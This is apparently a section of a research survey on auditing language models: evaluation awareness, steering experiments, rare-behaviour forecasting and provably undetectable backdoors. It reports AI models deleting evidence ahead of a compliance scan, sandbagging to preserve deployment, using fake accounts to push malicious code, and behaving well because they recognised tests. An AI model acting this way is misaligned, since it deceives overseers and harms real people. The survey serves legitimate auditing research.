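1. Understanding: a model reads the description and any example transcripts, and works out how the behaviour might show itself.
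2. Ideation: a model invents scenarios, each with a simulated user and a system prompt.
3. Rollout: a model acts out each scenario, playing the user and making up the results of any tools, until it elicits the behaviour or runs out of turns.
4. Judgment: a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and another model summarizes the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured it for four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of behaviour and model. One behaviour was a model favouring itself when asked to judge between options. In a separate comparison of four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased towards itself, matching the result in its system card. Claude Sonnet 4 became less biased when it could reason for longer, because it more often recognized the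 conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

To check the scores, the researchers used system prompts to give models ten different quirks. For nine of the ten, Bloom clearly separated models with the quirk from the same models without it. The exception was self-promotion, which the unmodified model showed just as often. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

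Like the rates in *WeirdChat*, an elicitation rate doesn't show how often users will see the behaviour. The rate also depends on how well the model playing the user elicits the behaviour. One model organism grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Its average score was only about 1 point above the unmodified model's when GPT-5 played the user, but about 6 points above when other models did.

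The number of conversations can also overstate the amount of evidence. At one setting, a set of 50 conversations consists of ten scenarios in five versions each. If all versions of a scenario turned out the same way, the auditor would effectively have ten results.

In an audit of a released model, an error that the auditor and judge share could go unnoticed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's evaluators, which come mostly from the same model family as the model under test.

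### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Models often identify invented scenarios as tests. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 "honeypots", scenarios in which the model could misbehave for its own benefit. The model's output mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, and the model misbehaved in none of the scenarios. In another suite of about 52,000 prompts, it acted deceptively twice.

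The model might have behaved well in these tests only because it recognized them as tests. Apollo Research, which tested it independently, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being evaluated, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic withheld the full results of a similar suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognized the scenarios, according to a system card passage that Willison quotes.

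A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so an auditor who discards only the conversations that mention a test could miss some cases. To look for signs of this unspoken recognition inside Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared the latents' activations in an early version of the model and the final one. On the honeypots and similar tests, the latents whose activation grew most during training included ones for fake, fictional or machine-generated text.

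Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between the next-token logits z of Sonnet 4.5 and an older model:

z_amplified = z_new + α · (z_new − z_old)

With α = 1, the amplified model called one scenario a test, although Sonnet 4.5 itself had not. The information was apparently present in the logits but did not appear in Sonnet 4.5's reply.

Anthropic then steered the model away from 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were latents for concepts such as fiction or living in a simulation. The other four came from contrasting sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The table shows the results on three sets of scenarios:

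| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, highest rate with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. For most vectors, suppression left the misbehaviour rate at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%.

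As a control, Anthropic steered with ten randomly chosen latents of the same length as the latents under test. These reduced mentions of tests less than the latents under test did, and they produced no misbehaviour. Because latents are meaningful directions, they are a stricter control than random vectors. If each latent ran on all 100 honeypots, there was no misbehaviour in 1,000 attempts, so general disruption is unlikely to explain a misbehaviour rate of 8%. However, the control did not match the lengths of the four contrastive vectors, which Anthropic had not standardized.

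The small effects are harder to interpret. Each rate is the share of the 100 scenarios in which the model misbehaved, so 1% means one scenario and 8% means eight. The rates don't measure the chance of misbehaviour within each scenario, because the model always output its most likely next token. Anthropic had also tuned the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible without badly degrading the text.

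In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally, the model refused to delete anything and didn't mention a test. With one of the contrastive vectors suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

This suggests that the model's unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to its refusal. But as with other steering results, the vector itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour. The steered model never reasoned about the deletion, which is unusual in natural cases of misbehaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired its reasoning. The vector might also represent ethical behaviour, although none of the contrasting sentences refer to right or wrong.

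Anthropic repeated the experiment in its automated audits, using 50 seeds. Several vectors increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects far exceeded those of random latents. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios and did not pursue goals of its own. Even then, it scored no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explains some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, which is a reasonable reading. The experiment measures how much the test results depend on one internal state. The rates measured under steering don't estimate the model's behaviour in real use, because the scenarios are still artificial.

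### Later Claude models

Anthropic used this kind of steering again on Claude Opus 4.6. It modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse when a request looks real, or wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would also wonder this with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check how often the unsteered model raises the possibility of a test when real users attempt misuse.

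Suppressing the awareness raised deceptive behaviour more sharply in Claude Opus 4.7 than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model.

Steering can also help to explain misbehaviour that auditors have already found. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an investigation of the model's reckless actions. Steering with vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while vectors for frustration or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Activations recorded without steering also support this explanation, since they showed raised positive emotion just before destructive actions.

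For its autumn 2026 models, Anthropic reported how often test awareness seemed to affect a choice. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, lists the share of transcripts that reached this score:

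| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same model with stricter safeguards, so the objection applies to it too.

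We can get a rough bound by setting those transcripts aside. Even if all the observed misbehaviour came from the other 57%, the rate among them would be 1/0.57, or about 1.75, times the overall rate. But this assumes that the model was unaware it was being tested in all of the remaining transcripts, and it doesn't show how the model would have behaved in the 43% if it had thought they were real.

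Models that recognise they are being tested don't always behave well. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, which named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment. Measures of awareness can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic found more verbalised awareness in that model than in other recent ones, while data from Petri suggested the opposite.

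### Which features of a scenario matter

If a model's behaviour depends on the scenario, an auditor needs to know which features of it to vary. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measured how 12 features affected unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models and 11 test environments. Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model pursuing its own aims, and six were not.

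The researchers estimated the effects with Bayesian generalized linear models. For behaviour that either happens or doesn't, such a model usually has the form

log odds of misbehaviour = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

where xₖ is 1 if feature k is present and 0 otherwise, and bₖ is the size of its effect. If a model misbehaves 10% of the time and a feature has an effect of 0.7, adding the feature roughly doubles the odds and raises the rate to 18%. The researchers also took steps against circular analysis, in which someone picks out scenarios because they show an effect and then uses the same scenarios to measure it.

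Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. Strategic features didn't become more or less influential as models became more capable, although there was some evidence that more capable models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals. An audit that varied only what the model stood to gain or lose would therefore miss many of the conditions that affect its behaviour. A single instance of misbehaviour is also weak evidence of strategic intent, since an incidental detail of the scenario may have caused it.

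UK AISI tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 would sabotage research, and found no instances of sabotage. The models couldn't reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run in the test setup from real deployment data, but they could sometimes recognize the scenarios that tested safety. AISI warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, which these tests might not catch. It sees a key next step in optimizing scenarios to find failures while keeping them realistic.

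### Misconduct after an audit

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 in its tests. It also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that the model's activations indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive.

AISI later gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

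The audit had found this kind of behaviour, but its results didn't lead anyone to expect how often it occurred in this setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and the earlier incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in previous system cards.

The rate in ordinary use was much lower than in the hacking challenges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts attempts to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company, and describes the rate for Mythos 5 as similar. Neither the rate in ordinary use nor the rate in the challenges would have been a good guide to the other, though they aren't directly comparable, because one run of a challenge can contain many completions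 and monitoring may miss some attempts.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Better scores alone can't settle this, because either cause could produce them.

### Anthropic's position and METR's review

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after cybersecurity incidents. The estimate was still "low" three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores to date on the automated audit, which used roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic says in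 *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it has broadened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledges that they still have limits.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the full argument that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

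Searches for hidden behaviours are meant to find misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from such misalignment is low, not that it is unlikely to exist. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists that this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

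METR (2026), an outside evaluator, studied how Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research before the model's release, but did not try to assess its alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low for Mythos 5.2.

The most direct outside judgement is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by three METR researchers. They also thought the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were effective. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the risk is low because of what current models can't do,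 and it may not stay low for more capable models that get equally good audit scores.

The researchers' review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. They expect future reviews to have different terms because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

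## What a search that finds nothing shows

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of Anthropic's 100 honeypots, but its true rate of misbehaviour in such scenarios could still have been as high as 3%. This figure comes from the rule of three, under which zero failures in n independent trials imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/n.

To derive the rule, suppose the failure rate is r. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn), which equals 5% when rn is ln 20, or about 3. So 3,000 clean conversations put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day.

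The rule requires independent trials. If a set of 50 Bloom conversations amounts to only ten independent results, the bound is 26% instead of 6%. The trials must also come from the population the claim is about. Clean results on honeypots put a bound on the failure rate in honeypots, but ordinary users rarely send anything similar.

### Why the rule fails for an optimized search

A standard run of greedy coordinate gradient makes about 256,000 exact checks. If none of them produces the target behaviour, the rule of three can't be used to put the behaviour's rate below 1 in 85,000, because the checks are neither independent nor randomly sampled. The 512 candidates in each step differ from the current prompt by at most one token, so they tend to fail for the same reason. The algorithm also picks its prompts by their loss, so even a correct failure rate for those prompts would be weak evidence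 about the prompts that people write.

An optimizer's results can make a behaviour seem more or less common than it is. The optimizer may find a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 10²⁰, which no practical amount of random sampling would reveal. It may also miss a behaviour that occurs in 1% of real conversations, for example because it changes only the end of the prompt while the behaviour depends on something earlier. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes both points about optimization and proposes a way to learn more from ordinary test queries instead.

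### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

One method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows the target behaviour. A query that produces a refusal every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Measuring this probability gives the auditor a number for every query, even if no reply in the test showed the behaviour.

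Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain worse ones. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. The forecast assumes the Gumbel pattern, in which the high end of the scores lies close to a straight line:

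log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to find Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and converting the score back to a probability gives

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore divides −log Q by the same amount. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5:

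| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

If the auditor had sent each of the 1,000 test queries once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. The rule of three would then have allowed up to 300 failures in 100,000 queries. The forecast instead puts the chance of even one failure in 100,000 queries at roughly 10%, and predicts that the riskiest query will fail about once in 60 attempts.

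Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared each forecast with the true value. In most of these tests, the target behaviour was one specific sentence, whose probability the model can compute without sampling any replies.

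The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

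In a second set of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown, under 100,000 system prompts. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the sample had made that answer more likely than not, which is when an auditor most needs a forecast.

### When the test queries differ from real ones

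The forecast assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two distributions differ. They suggest collecting test queries from past use or a small beta test, but people may change how they use a model as they learn what it can do, and attackers will adapt to its defences.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about demeaning people, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the worst rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings overstates the typical effect, and the first figure is too small to check by sampling. Even so, a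 test set with only one version of each request could badly misjudge the risk.

Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to predict the highest risk in 70% of these rewordings from the other 30%, and the predictions matched the actual values well. But they split the rewordings at random, so both parts contained versions of the same requests. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

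The straight-line forecast can also fail even if the distribution doesn't change. Suppose one real query in a million contains a trigger that makes the model misbehave every time. A sample of 1,000 queries will almost certainly contain no trigger, and the elicitation probabilities of those queries may not indicate that one exists. The forecast works for risks that increase gradually from query to query, which may not be true of a backdoor.

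### Estimating the rate for one query

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Such counts are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a request that never produces a harmful reply still has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 samples.

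Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed. Angell and colleagues sampled replies from a version of the model that they had steered towards harmful answers, then corrected for the steering:

estimated rate = average of h(y) · p(y | x) / q(y | x), with y drawn from q

Here h(y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the reply's probabilities under the original and steered models. Suppose the steered model gives a harmful reply half the time, and each such reply is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The propensity bound uses the same ratio but averages its logarithm, so it gives a lower limit rather than an estimate.

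This matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires white-box access, and it can be badly wrong if the steered model rarely produces the kind of harmful reply that the original would give. For one request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, although a rewording of the same request had an estimated risk of 14%. A language model gives every possible reply some probability, so a zero means only that the sampler found no harmful replies.

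Other methods bias the sampling differently. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a proposal model made by changing the original model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples only from the original model, but devotes more of the sampling to replies whose opening words look likely to lead to the rare event.

### Estimating how many inputs cause a behaviour

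*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a related problem in which the input is random and the model always outputs its most likely token. It compares two approaches to estimating the probability that a random input makes the model output a chosen token, when that probability is too small to measure by sampling.

One method uses importance sampling on inputs. It searches for inputs that make the chosen token likely, then corrects for drawing them more often than they normally occur. Suppose a behaviour occurs on one input in a million, and the method draws each such input 100,000 times as often as it normally occurs. About 10% of the samples will then show the behaviour. Each of those samples is counted as 1/100,000 of a sample, so the estimate is again one in a million.

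The other approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the region where the model outputs the chosen token, without searching for inputs that produce it. The best-known version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into a part that points towards the chosen token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 10,000 recorded activations into 100 million artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

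Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't know.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a measure that doesn't need this adjustment. They used the same models and 256 tokens whose true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, came from runs on about 4.3 billion random inputs. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but usually overestimated the probabilities. The earlier adjustment could add a constant to every estimate, which probably hid much of the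 error caused by importance sampling's zeros.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose 10% of activations come within a certain distance of producing the token, 10% of those come closer still, and so on for six levels. The estimate is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At each level, the algorithm discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly.

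When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophic behaviour might therefore prefer QLD even though it is less accurate overall.

These results come from a much simpler setting than an audit of a chatbot. The inputs were random sequences of independent tokens, the behaviour was a single output token, and the largest model had four layers. Activation methods may also count states that no prompt can reach. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, not as certified bounds.

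Estimating the probability of a behaviour can be easy even when finding an example is practically impossible. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into an apparently random 256-bit number. Suppose a model misbehaves only when that number takes one particular value. Nobody knows how to find such an input, but if the outputs are spread evenly, the probability of misbehaviour is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. An auditor can work this out by examining how the model makes its decision, without seeing it misbehave.

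*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops a method of this sort for simple networks with random weights. The method starts with the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it estimated probabilities of about 2 in a million with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 ordinary samples. That many samples would usually contain no examples of an event this rare.

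The method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation doesn't account for. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the center is far from being able to train frontier models with such estimates.

### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

Cryptography limits what any search can guarantee. A digital signature is a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A backdoor can be built to open only for inputs that carry a valid signature. The model then contains what is needed to check the signature, but only the attacker has the key, so searching the model for a trigger amounts to trying to forge a signature.

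*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved two versions of this result for classifiers. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. With the key, the company could get any application approved by making a tiny change to it.

The first theorem applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Under that assumption, a tester who has realistic computing power and can only send inputs and read outputs can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones. The theorem doesn't cover a white-box auditor, who might notice the lock in the weights or find an activation change that bypasses it.

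The second theorem does cover an auditor with the complete model and its training data, but only for two simple kinds of classifier, those that learn from random features of their inputs and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as is generally assumed, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Nobody has extended this proof to an ordinary trained transformer.

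*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) applies the idea of a cryptographic lock to transformers. Its backdoor is "unelicitable", meaning that a defender with limited computing power can't set it off without the key, even with full white-box access. This depends on the security of the underlying cryptography. An unelicitable backdoor may still be detectable, since an auditor might recognize that the weights contain something unusual without being able to find out what it does.

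*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano and colleagues, studies when it is possible to defend against backdoors. In their setting, the attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on a trigger and almost the same everywhere else. The defender only has to recognize the trigger when it arrives as an input, not find it in advance. The attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick an input that happens to be easy to hide.

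With unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. Intuitively, a defender who can learn a clean copy can compare its output with the suspect model's on each new input. With limited computing power, defence is sometimes possible even when learning isn't. But under cryptographic assumptions, it is impossible if the functions are complex enough to allow obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how.

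All the impossibility proofs assume an attacker who deliberately builds the backdoor. They rule out a general test that could certify any model as free of hidden behaviour, which matters to anyone using a model from an untrusted developer. They don't show that ordinary training would produce a cryptographic lock by accident. When a model learns a behaviour from data, inputs that resemble the trigger often partly activate it, as they did with several planted backdoors, and a search can use those partial responses.

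An accidental behaviour could still be very hard to elicit. A model that misbehaves only when convinced that nobody is testing it can pass an audit without any cryptography if the auditors can't make their scenarios convincing. More realistic scenarios might solve this problem, but they would not help auditors forge a digital signature needed to trigger a hidden behaviour.

### What a failed search can support

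A failed search should lower an auditor's estimate that a behaviour exists, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find it. Let π be the probability the auditor gave the behaviour beforehand, and d the chance that the search would have found it if it were there. If the auditor checks every apparent success, so that there are no false alarms, the probability after a failed search is

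π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

If π is 20% and d is 90%, a failed search lowers the probability to 2.4%. If d is only 5%, the probability falls only to 19.2%. If d is close to zero, as it seemed to be for the prompt searches that recovered no multi-token passwords, the failure is almost no evidence that the behaviour is absent.

Auditors can estimate d by running the same search on models with planted behaviours. Separately chosen behaviours can serve as independent trials, so the rule of three applies. If a search finds all 30 planted behaviours, its miss rate for behaviours of that kind is below about 10% with 95% confidence. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so a perfect score would still allow a miss rate of up to about 20% across behaviours.

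This estimate holds for a real model only if the real behaviour is about as hard to find as the planted ones. Detection rates depend heavily on how researchers plant a behaviour, so an auditor should use the lowest rate that plausibly applies.

A useful report of a failed search would give the behaviour, the kinds of prompt or activation change the search allowed, the optimizer and its budget, and how often the search finds comparable planted behaviours. The conclusion might be that this search finds about 80% of planted backdoors with topic-based triggers and found none in the new model. That would be good evidence against a similar backdoor, but not against one triggered by a password. The conclusion would also apply only to that optimizer, since newer ones have found prompts that dozens of earlier methods missed.

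Repeating a search that found nothing may add little evidence that a behaviour is absent. If each run has an independent 50% chance of finding a behaviour, five runs will find it 97% of the time. But if the search always finds the same half of all behaviours and misses the rest, five runs are no better than one. Auditors can tell these cases apart by repeating the search on each model with a planted behaviour and checking whether it misses the same behaviours every time.
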